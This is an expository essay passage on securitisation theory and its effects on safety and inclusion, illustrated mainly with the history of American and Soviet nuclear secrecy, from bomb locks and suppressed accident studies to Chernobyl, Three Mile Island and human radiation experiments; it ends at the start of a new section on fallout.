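# Securitisation of technology policy and its effects on safety and inclusion

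## What does it mean to treat a technology as a security matter?

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The term comes from international relations, where scholars in Copenhagen developed it at the end of the 1980s. Others have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and other issues. Governments treated nuclear physics this way in the 1940s, later did the same with encryption and research on dangerous pathogens, and in 2025 and 2026 increasingly did so with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that they serve civilian purposes as well as harmful or military ones, so security restrictions that governments aim at an enemy also constrain reactor engineers, banks that encrypt their payments and vaccine researchers.

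Until the late 1980s, most security scholars studied military force. As the Cold War ended, some wanted the field to include poverty, migration and environmental damage as well. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, warned that the word "security" would stretch to cover "the whole social and political agenda", as Baele and Thomson report in *Securitization Theory*. So he asked instead how anything comes to count as a security problem.

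His answer drew on the philosopher John L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform actions instead of describing them. For example, a person gets married by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought that "this is a matter of national security" worked the same way. A minister who says it appears to state a fact but is in practice claiming special powers to deal with the issue.

Whether the danger is real is a separate question, and public alarm is a poor guide to the answer. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory entry on a legal-theory site, compares terrorism with road accidents, which kill far more people each year. Societies tolerate road deaths, but since September 2001 they have suspended civil rights, built large surveillance programmes and gone to war in response to terrorism.

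### How an issue becomes a security matter

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory has five parts, all of which appear in the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Securitisation requires a speaker, called the securitising actor. This is usually a person or body with authority, such as a head of government or a ministry, though the 1998 book also counts lobbyists and pressure groups. In 2002 and 2003, George W. Bush and Tony Blair took that role. The actor names a threat, which in their case was weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly had ready for use. The actor also names something the threat could destroy, which scholars call the referent object. It can be a state, a population, an economy, a nation's identity or even an animal species, but listeners must think it has a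 right to survive. Buzan and Wæver later coined the word macrosecuritisation for cases in which the referent object is larger than a state, usually humanity, and several such attempts have failed.

So far, this is only an attempt, called a securitising move. It becomes securitisation if the relevant audience accepts it, which may be the voters, a parliament, a cabinet or a few generals. Acceptance opens the way to extraordinary measures, meaning actions that ordinary rules would not allow, such as secrecy, suspended procedure, the use of force and the exclusion of people by nationality. The 1998 book, as quoted by Critical Legal Thinking, describes the state as "claiming a right to use whatever means are necessary".

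Blair's case shows how hard it can be to identify the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) uses it to separate moral support from a formal mandate, a distinction taken from the scholar Paul Roe. Parliament's vote was enough for Blair, even though British public opinion did not back him. This matters for technology policy because the body that can grant the powers is often small, such as a committee that hears classified briefings or an agency that can add an item to a control list by itself. Iraq also shows that a move can succeed on a false claim, since inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no such stockpiles.

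Moves can fail, and the 1998 book gives three conditions that make success more likely. The speaker has to follow the expected form, presenting a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs enough standing for the audience to believe the claim. Finally, the thing in question should be of a kind that people already fear, such as tanks or poisoned water. Climate change is the usual example of a move that has at least partly failed. Politicians have called it an existential threat for years, yet Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, report from the earlier literature that extraordinary policies have mostly not followed. Existing institutions can also get in the way. Drawing on work by Mark Rhinard and others, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, point to divided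 authority among ministries and levels of government, cultures that tolerate the danger in question, and established industries with an interest in not treating it as a danger.

The test for acceptance is the weak part of this account. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that the argument gain enough "resonance" for emergency measures to become possible, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that it is unclear how to measure this. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so the analyst still has to decide how much change is enough. In practice, the extraordinary measures are the best evidence to look for. If a president gives a speech about a deadly technology and the rules on licensing, publication and hiring stay the same, it is hard to argue that the speech has securitised the technology.

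### Routine, risk and ordinary politics

The first generation of scholars put much weight on speeches, perhaps partly because speeches are easy to find. Didier Bigo, a political sociologist in Paris, studied police officers, border officials and intelligence services in Europe and came to think that much securitisation happens outside speeches. His account is central to what others call the Paris School. In it, professionals make something a security matter through daily routines such as putting it on a watch list, writing a profile, linking databases or holding regular meetings about it, even if no minister ever declares an emergency. Baele and Thomson give the example of migration. Officials who put up border fences, or connect security databases with databases built for other purposes, carry out security measures without any securitising move. They also implicitly teach the public to see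 migrants as a danger.

Under Bigo's revision, a researcher studying technology policy would look for routine administrative measures as well as speeches. A form on which a laboratory reports the nationality of its staff, or an export list that grows by a few entries a year, may do more to make a technology a security matter than a presidential address. The revision also makes it less clear how that treatment would end, because a database with a budget and a staff has no obvious end date, whereas a parliament can end an emergency it declared.

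Olaf Corry's revision, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), distinguishes talk of risk from talk of threat. Corry thinks the two follow different logics, although scholars had got used to treating the first as a newer and wider form of the second. Threat logic deals with direct causes of harm, such as an enemy, a weapon or an attack on its way. Risk logic deals with the conditions that make harm possible, and it leads to long-term precautions such as safety margins, monitoring and reserves. A government can hope to defeat an enemy but can only manage these conditions. Corry therefore treats the politics of risk as distinct from securitisation, "with its own advantages and dangers".

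Not everyone separates risk from securitisation as Corry does. Thomas Diez and his co-authors, whose scheme Mees and Surian adopt, put threat and risk on one continuum and call both securitisation. Barquet and colleagues also use a scale, which runs from normal policymaking through degrees of risk politics to full emergency treatment. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how we judge safety rules. If risk logic is weak securitisation, every strict safety rule is a step towards emergency powers, whereas on Corry's view a government can take a danger very seriously without moving towards them. Corry's view seems to me too strict for some cases, but it fits ordinary technology policy better, because aviation and medicines have been under demanding risk rules for decades and nobody treats aircraft engineers or pharmacists as enemies.

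That leaves three ways to handle a danger: threat logic, risk logic and normal politics. An official could rewrite this invented sentence in any of the three ways: "Desktop DNA printers are now cheap enough for most university laboratories to buy." The actors and tools in the table are based, with some additions, on the lists that Mees and Surian used to sort Dutch policy documents and on Barquet and colleagues' account of normal policymaking.

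| Way of handling it | The sentence, rewritten | Who takes charge | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal politics | "Most university laboratories can now afford a desktop DNA printer, and the ministry will ask researchers and manufacturers how equipment grants should change." | Science ministry, universities, firms, parliament | Budgets, consultation, ordinary law |
| Risk logic | "As desktop DNA printers spread, so does the probability that somebody will make a dangerous sequence; owners will screen orders and report incidents, and the ministry will review the limits each year." | Risk managers, scientists, insurers | Risk assessment, monitoring, precautionary limits |
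| Threat logic | "Our enemies can now build a plague on a desktop, and the government is taking immediate control of every DNA printer and barring foreign nationals from using one." | Armed forces, police, intelligence services | Surveillance, secrecy, seizure, exclusion |

The machine and its price are the same in both versions. In the risk version, the concern is "somebody", which includes a careless graduate student as well as a terrorist. The threat version includes only enemies, so it leaves out the student, who may be the more likely source of harm. The ban on foreign nationals appears only in the threat version because only that version links the danger to nationality.

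Risk logic does not guarantee an open debate, however. Barquet and colleagues compared how four cities, Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, prepare for floods and other effects of climate change. The details varied, but in every city the language of risk had left the matter to technical experts and pushed wider social questions aside. Barquet and colleagues also suspect that the lack of urgency holds back bolder measures.

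The Dutch evidence on funding is more favourable. Flood protection in the Netherlands has its own law, a commissioner and a fund of about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Mees and Surian, working from 19 national policy documents and seven interviews, found signs of risk logic in water policy but no comparable signs for heat or drought. They also found that policy concentrated on buildings and neglected health care and the capacities of vulnerable groups. The money cannot simply be credited to the framing, because floods differ from weapons and the Dutch were protecting themselves against the sea long before anyone spoke of risk management.

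### Can securitisation be right?

Wæver himself considers securitisation usually a bad sign. He challenges, on political grounds, the assumption that more security is always better. Once an issue counts as a matter of survival, leaders gain control over it and opponents lose room to object. It can also lead to what scholars call the security dilemma, in which other states cannot tell whether a neighbour's precautions are defensive, so they take their own and everyone ends up less secure. Wæver prefers desecuritisation, which means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary law and debate. He and his co-authors accept that some cases leave no choice, such as an aggressor who will not negotiate, but even then they regard the emergency as a failure of normal politics.

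Some critics reply that ordinary politics is sometimes too slow. Critical Legal Thinking mentions the argument that the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitise it, since nothing else will raise the resources needed. Lene Hansen, who works in the Copenhagen tradition herself, argues that scholars who study only the speeches of the powerful miss people for whom speaking up is itself dangerous. She gives the example of honour killings. Her point also applies to desecuritisation, because returning an issue to ordinary debate helps only those who can take part in it.

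In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, proposes criteria for when securitisation is permissible, modelled on just war theory. To begin justly, a government must face a real threat to survival, and the thing it protects must deserve protection, which Floyd judges by whether it serves basic human needs. The government must sincerely intend to protect that thing, expect to do more good than harm, and have reason to think emergency measures will work better than the alternatives. The measures it then takes must fit the threat, respect certain human rights, and end when the threat does.

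Wæver and Floyd differ mainly over whether anyone can judge that a threat is real. Wæver sets that question aside and studies how people come to believe in threats, while Floyd has to address it because her first criterion depends on it. In hindsight, the Iraq case fails that criterion, but in early 2003 the governments claiming there was a threat also held most of the intelligence. Likewise, for many technologies, the officials who ask for emergency powers are the ones who have seen the classified evidence. Floyd's criteria still help clarify what a government ought to show, but judging whether it has done so requires evidence about effects, which is much more limited than the size of the budgets would suggest.

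### How to judge the effects

Safety means fewer people harmed, whether by accident, misuse or attack. Security is narrower and means protection against deliberate adversaries. A policy can improve one while weakening the other. For example, keeping a design secret from spies may also prevent inspectors from finding a fault in it. Inclusion means who has access to a technology, who takes part in decisions about it, and who bears its harms. An introduction to securitisation theory from E-International Relations recommends asking, of any security claim, who is to be protected, from what and by whom. Its example is suicide terrorism, which leaders call a global threat although it frightens some people far more than others.

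Claiming that a measure made people safer means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The comparison is even harder when the danger is rare. Suppose attacks occur at random, on average once in twenty years, and ten years pass without one after the government introduces a strict control. Without the control, the chance of a decade with no attacks would still be about six in ten (e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61). The period without an attack would have to last about sixty years before the chance of it happening without the control fell to one in twenty.

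Deterrence also makes it hard to judge whether a control works, because an attacker who gives up before starting leaves no trace. Supporters of the control can take the absence of attacks as success, while critics can take it as a sign that the danger was always small. The agencies in charge may know more, but they can classify foiled plots, near misses and accidents, and choose which to release.

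Counter-terrorism research had produced few rigorous evaluations by 2006, even though American spending on homeland security outside the defence budget had risen from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a systematic review, which is a search by fixed rules for every study on a question. It found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, of which only seven contained an evaluation of a counter-terrorism measure that was at least moderately rigorous.

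Airport metal detectors had the best results in those seven studies, reducing hijackings. But attackers may have switched to bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking, so the fall in hijackings may overstate the gain in safety. Fortified embassies did not appear to reduce attacks on diplomats. Harsher punishment for hijackers had no discernible effect, nor did United Nations resolutions without metal detectors. Military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, led to more attacks in the short run. Seven studies are a small basis for these findings, as Lum and colleagues warn, and the lack of an evaluation does not mean that a measure failed.

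Lum and colleagues' account of a February 2004 congressional hearing on effective strategies against terrorism suggests why so little evidence existed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined whether the national strategies stated a purpose, set goals and assigned responsibilities, but it did not connect any programme to a measured result such as the number of attacks. Lum and colleagues also thought some of the secrecy around counter-terrorism was unwarranted, and asked agencies to give researchers money and access.

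The review's October 2009 update was only a minor change of wording. Van Um and Pisoiu (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, surveyed the research published since the review and found more studies, but with contradictory results. Their main example is targeted killing. Researchers who count dead militants and lost sanctuaries call drone strikes a success, while those who count civilian deaths, new recruits or the damage to relations with Pakistan call the same strikes a failure. They found no systematic evidence to support security cameras, which many countries had installed to deter attacks.

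Van Um and Pisoiu found broad agreement that measures which infringe human rights, such as torture, do not work. That would be an important result for anyone who thinks that safety and inclusion conflict. But the two also show that some authors use rights violations as a measure of effectiveness, so in those cases the conclusion partly follows from how effectiveness was measured.

Even clear evidence that a measure worked would not settle whether securitisation was justified, because the framing, the measure and the danger occur together. Airports could have installed metal detectors under ordinary aviation rules, so the fall in hijackings is evidence that the detectors worked but little evidence for emergency powers. A defender of securitisation can reply that nobody would have paid for the detectors without the alarm. Researchers have since counted threat words in AI policy documents, but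 this method measures only the framing. Comparing securitised technologies with others is also misleading, because governments keep their harshest treatment for the technologies they think most dangerous. The treatment will therefore look bad even where it helps, just as hospitals look deadly if people inside them are compared with people outside.

Better comparisons are possible when two countries meet the same danger with different rules, or when one country changes its rules while the danger stays much the same. Opened archives also show what officials knew at the time. The harm a measure does, to a patient or a dismissed scientist, can often be counted directly. Counting such harms biases the record against security measures, because it is easier to identify people who lost a job or fell ill than attacks that were prevented. Secrecy biases the record in favour of these measures by hiding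 accidents and injuries while the files stay closed. How far the two biases offset each other depends on how many of the files are open. Many of the files on nuclear weapons, the oldest of the cases, are now open.

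## Did secrecy and military control make nuclear technology safer?

In 1946, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Congress gave control of nuclear technology to a civilian body, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but kept most of the army's wartime secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the AEC owned every plant that made parts for atomic bombs and all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors. Companies could work for it only as contractors.

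The act also created a new kind of secret called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document, but restricted data needed no such decision. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, points out that the wording allowed people to treat information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", according to a Physics World review. On that reading, a chemist with no government job who thought of a better way to enrich uranium could not legally publish it.

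Secrecy had mixed results in keeping nuclear weapons from rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies whom the Manhattan Project had vetted and admitted. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, who had no security clearance or access to restricted data. The government eventually dropped the case, and Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that officials had confirmed the secret by trying to suppress it. Secrecy may still have slowed other countries down.

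Secrecy also hindered civilian nuclear power, which the AEC, several power companies and Congress all wanted by the early 1950s, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would develop it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical information and let companies build reactors, though the government still owned the fuel. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the AEC then had to make and test weapons, promote private nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. The agency gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion.

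The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It had a legal right to know about all the AEC's activities, and Congress usually approved whatever it recommended. But the committee wanted more reactors built sooner, and often complained that the AEC's licensing rules were holding the industry back.

The licensing rules did not apply to the AEC's own weapons plants. The agency promised to run its reactors safely but allowed itself to depart from existing standards "when overriding national security considerations dictate". Its director of regulation could advise on those reactors but had no authority over them. The exemption was an extraordinary measure in securitisation scholars' sense, because it freed the plants that made bomb material from rules that a private power company had to follow.

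### Locks, safer bombs and guarded material

Treating nuclear technology as a security matter has its best safety record in the handling of the weapons themselves. In 1960 members of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases in Europe with scientists from the weapons laboratories. They found American nuclear bombs already loaded on allied aircraft. In one case, the main sign of American control was a lone American sentry. After reading the committee's report, President Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to the allies, and engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, began a crash programme to develop locks that would prevent a crew from arming a weapon without the right code.

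The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they put readiness first. Supporters of the locks on nuclear weapons changed their name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping to make them sound less restrictive to the military. The White House prevailed in Europe, where an order of March 1963, listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, gave the NATO locks the highest national priority. But for Minuteman missiles in the United States, the U.S. Department of Defense postponed a decision until a feasibility study was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

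The locks guarded against unauthorised use by American officers as well as by thieves and allies. General Horace Wade later recalled worrying that the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, could have launched the force himself under certain conditions. The secret system produced a good safeguard quickly, with money and engineers that few civilian agencies could have matched. But elected politicians and laboratory scientists with security clearances pushed for the locks against the wishes of the commanders in charge of the weapons.

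Protection against accidental detonation took much longer. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell, but a single switch stayed in the safe position. In 1968 the Defense Department required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash.

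Sandia engineers then found that they could not show that older weapons met these standards, because a fire might char a circuit board and let current reach the detonators. They designed a "strong link", which blocks electricity until it receives a unique signal, and a "weak link", which fails early in a fire, disabling the bomb. New weapons had both from the late 1970s. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia manager, pressed for changes to the older weapons for more than a decade. The military preferred to spend its money on new weapons and wanted to keep the existing ones on alert. The Pentagon did not take one of the worst designs, a short-range missile, off bombers kept ready for take-off until 1990, after Congress had asked outside physicists to examine the problem.

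Physical protection of uranium and plutonium also improved after a public warning. In the early years of private industry, the AEC relied heavily on the material's high price to motivate companies to protect it. In 1965 it could not account for some of the enriched uranium at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, enough to make several bombs. Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, became convinced that a small group could build a crude weapon from stolen material. Officials did little in response to his private warnings, so he made his case in the *New Yorker* in 1973 and in a book the next year. Companies complained about the cost of guards and barriers, but regulators tightened the rules during the 1970s. The publicity may have given thieves ideas, but it also informed members of Congress, who could demand better protection.

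No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and nobody has stolen one. Yet Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, concluded in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that luck had played a larger part than the armed forces admitted. He compared two theories of dangerous organisations. According to the first, good design, backup systems and a strong safety culture can make them highly reliable. According to the second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, small faults in complex systems with little slack will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw.

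Sagan's cases fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin made the alarm sound there as the signal for war, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway before an officer stopped them.

In 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there to watch the radar, so that commanders would know if an attack had destroyed it. If one of the bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber would have gone silent at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack. The extra safeguard had created a new way for an accident to be mistaken for an attack. Sagan also found that the military learned less than it could have from such events, because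 units that reported them risked blame and secrecy kept the details from others. His critics can fairly answer that the system survived all of these failures, but commanders could have learned more from near misses than from the absence of a catastrophe, and they did not always hear about the near misses.

### An accident study that the AEC did not publish

Most reactor research was not secret after 1954, but the AEC still had reasons to withhold bad news. In 1957 it published a study, WASH-740, which estimated that the worst imaginable reactor accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Congress used such estimates when it considered the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government covered part of the damage from a reactor accident. When the act came up for renewal,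 the Joint Committee wanted newer figures, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory began work on them in 1964.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had hoped for better news, but reactors had grown. In December 1964, Kenneth Downes of Brookhaven told the AEC that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania if the core of a large reactor melted, every safety system failed and the building had a large hole in it. The estimate of property damage rose to $17 billion.

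A second group, the Planning Research Corporation, tried to show that such an accident was very unlikely. It had records from 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) with no catastrophe. These records showed, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If the chance of catastrophe per reactor-year is *p*, the chance of none in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.002. Lowering the limit to one in a million by the same method would have required about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe. Expert judgement put the chance at perhaps one in a billion, two million times lower than the limit the operating record could support.

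Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC, showed the drafts to a committee of industry experts, and they urged the agency not to publish them. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, disagreed. The AEC was then considering reactors inside large cities while asking Congress to keep insuring the industry. Palfrey thought this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies themselves.

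Palfrey lost the argument. In June 1965 the AEC admitted in a two-page letter to the Joint Committee that damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but it gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the new work. When David Pesonen, a campaigner against a reactor in California, asked for the report, Palfrey himself replied that no new report existed. The AEC also had an informal deal with the coal lobby, under which the agency would not attack coal over air pollution and coal companies would not attack nuclear power over safety.

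Walker calls the decision to withhold the update "inept as well as ill-advised" but doubts that it deprived engineers of important insights, since the update contained no major advance in method or data. If he is right, the direct loss to safety was small. People who lived near proposed reactors lost more, because they could not weigh figures that the industry had already seen. The study was not at risk from foreign spies, and the AEC withheld it to protect the industry's growth. But rivalry with the Soviet Union was one reason Congress had made that growth a national goal and had made the AEC both promoter and regulator. Congress passed a law in 1974 that abolished the AEC, and in 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors but not control of the weapons plants.

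### Mayak and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union was more secretive than the United States, and it concealed some accidents. On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, after its cooling failed and the waste dried out and heated up. The explosion contaminated thousands of square kilometres. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away without telling them why, many of them only months later, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

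The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the 1957 waste tank explosion at the Soviet Mayak plant in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had known of an accident for years and kept quiet. American weapons plants also stored hot liquid waste in tanks, so their engineers could have used a full account. Secrecy is harder to blame for the explosion itself, because haste, poor instruments and a badly maintained cooling system would have been dangerous in an open plant too.

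The link between withheld information and an accident is easier to trace at Chernobyl, because investigators followed one design fault from its discovery to the disaster. Their main findings are in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, better known as INSAG-7.

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the reaction. In the RBMK, the Soviet design at Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorber could slow it.

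An emergency shutdown slowed the reactor strongly when the equivalent of about 30 rods was already in the core, but with seven it sped the reactor up for the first eight seconds.

Physicists measured the effect in late 1983 during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. They proposed better rods and a limit on how many an operator could fully raise. The chief designer's organisation told all RBMK plants that it intended to impose such a limit. It never did, and nobody corrected the rods before the accident. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

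The plants had received notice of the fault, so it was not a complete secret, but nobody explained it to the operators. They had a rule to shut down if the margin fell to 15 rods, but they thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the core. A member of the Chernobyl staff, who had good reason to defend himself and his colleagues, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that no RBMK document mentioned the reversal of the emergency system. The margin was also hard to check, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

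On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl began a test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, with nearly all the control rods raised. The emergency shutdown came just before the surge that destroyed the reactor. The IAEA advisers accept that the exact trigger may never be certain, and they still blame the operators for improvising changes to the test. But they consider it "reprehensible" that a fault in the reactor had been known for so long and not corrected.

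At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts put almost all the blame on the operators. They admitted some design flaws but left out the effect of the control rods. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described one of the admitted flaws, the way steam in the cooling water sped up the reaction. Foreign analysts noticed that the published explanation did not easily account for the size of the surge and looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect only in 1987. An official interviewed by Nuclear Engineering International recalled telling the head of the Soviet nuclear inspectorate in 1989 that the causes presented to the world seemed to be false.

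INSAG-7 blames the Chernobyl accident mainly on poor communication, weak safety analysis, pressure to produce electricity and a regulator without real independence. The plant's operators, for example, did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad, because the organisations that ran the plants did not share such information. A Soviet commission also blamed outdated computers. An open industry can have all these problems, so it is unclear how much secrecy contributed. But INSAG-7 says that independent review would surely have exposed the design faults, and such review is hard in a closed industry. After the accident, engineers developed a fast shutdown system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds instead of 18, so the shutdown could have been much quicker.

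### Three Mile Island and the reforms that followed

A warning also failed to reach operators in the United States. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply because they thought the reactor had too much water. About half of the core melted, although little radiation reached the public. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake when a similar valve stuck in 1977. An engineer at the reactor manufacturer had then warned in writing that the mistake could cause a serious accident, but the staff at Three Mile Island had not received the warning.

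President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, which held hearings and published its report within seven months. It found that people throughout the industry had come to believe the plants were safe enough. It also criticised the new regulator as well as the companies, so splitting the AEC had not been enough. The commission called for better training, clearer control rooms and a systematic way to collect and share operating experience.

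Power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant, and it circulates accounts of faults so that other operators will recognise them. Each company has a reason to take part, because an accident at the worst plant could close all the others. However, the institute does not publish its ratings of individual plants. Managers may speak more frankly to colleagues than to reporters, but people living near a plant cannot find out how it was rated.

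According to the IAEA, the Soviet Union had not acted on these lessons by 1986. The reports were publicly available, but the Soviet industry still had no effective system for learning from operating experience.

American weapons reactors can also be compared with the country's commercial reactors, because they were exempt from civilian licensing. In 1988 Congress released a list of about 30 serious incidents at the Savannah River plant since 1957, and officials in Washington said nobody had told them about many of these. After Chernobyl, outside scientists examined the weapons reactors and criticised the government for leaving too much of their safety to the contractors. The N Reactor at Hanford, which used graphite as Chernobyl's did, closed for safety work in January 1987 and never returned to service. The weapons reactors differed from commercial ones in age and design, so the exemption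 from licensing cannot explain all their problems, but problems did last longer at reactors that outsiders could not examine.

### Experience or openness?

Another explanation, which has some merit, is that nuclear technology became safer mainly because engineers got better at it. The average American power reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year in 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over that period, companies also bought better instruments, trained staff on simulators and gained hundreds of reactor-years of practice, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from shared reports alone.

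The dates suggest, though, that engineering knowledge was often available well before anyone used it.

| Danger | Somebody inside knew by | Remedy began | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak control of bombs in Europe | 1960 | 1961–63 | A congressional committee's report to the president |
| Older bombs that might detonate in a fire | Early 1970s | For one of the worst designs, 1990 | Outside physicists and Congress |
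| Operators misreading a stuck valve | 1977 | 1979 | Three Mile Island |
| RBMK rods that could speed up the reaction | 1983 | 1986 | Chernobyl |

In all these cases something went wrong or nearly did, so they leave out the faults that engineers found and quietly fixed. They still count against the idea that experience was enough, because in each one the experience already existed but either had not reached the people who needed it or had reached people who lacked the power to act on it.

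The US Navy's record is the main evidence against the view that openness made nuclear technology safer. Its reactors were secret and under military control, and they have never had a known meltdown or other serious reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for three decades, interviewed officers himself and demanded frequent reports of faults from every ship. He held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he both built reactors and oversaw their safety, a combination that had worked badly for civilian power. The first president of the power companies' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was one of his former submarine captains.

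The Soviet navy was at least as secretive as the US Navy, and its submarines had several fatal reactor accidents, including one aboard K-19 in 1961 that killed eight men within weeks. Secrecy towards outsiders cannot explain the difference in the two fleets' safety records. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US programme until 1982, had a large budget and a limited number of designs, and did not have to sell electricity. He also made sure that crews learned of faults on other ships. Few organisations have had those advantages, and outsiders could not check whether the US Navy kept them after he left.

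## Who bore the costs of nuclear secrecy?

In the 1940s and 1950s, the American nuclear programme exposed many thousands of people to radiation, and officials shared what they knew about the danger with few of them. Much of the evidence comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in January 1994 after a New Mexico newspaper identified patients whom government doctors had injected with plutonium. The committee's final report, published in October 1995, draws on files that agencies had kept closed for decades. In several cases, those files show officials keeping information from potential litigants and voters, with little evidence that they were worried about the Soviet Union learning it.

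### Patients in experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes it so they could set safe limits for workers in bomb plants. As far as the records show, almost none of the patients knew what the injections contained.

At first the secrecy had a military purpose, because even the existence of plutonium was secret until August 1945. By 1947 officials had other reasons. An AEC memo quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Plutonium safety procedures relied on data from the injections, but the public could not obtain the report until 1971, according to the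 Department of Energy.

The AEC also wrote rules for research on patients in 1947, including one requiring informed consent, but hardly circulated them among its own researchers. ACHRE's *National Security and Governmental Prestige* describes how officials then used informed consent as a test for releasing old files, so an experiment could apparently stay secret because the doctors had not asked for consent.

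In the 1950s, researchers measuring fallout in human tissue used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn babies. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found clear evidence that officials had worried about public relations, but struggled to find a national security reason for the cover story in the records. Surviving participants in the research also struggled to give one in 1995.

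The committee accepted that some secrecy had been justified in many cases, and found that agencies had rarely classified the existence of human radiation research after about 1950. Most of the experiments it reviewed used small amounts of radioactive tracer that probably harmed nobody. It is hard to show whether the plutonium injections made anyone ill, so the clearest wrong to those patients was that doctors gave them no choice. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the committee recommended an apology and compensation where officials had covered up facts to avoid embarrassment or liability. In 1996, about fifty years after the injections, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 of the people it had injected, 11 with plutonium and one with uranium.

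### People living under the fallout

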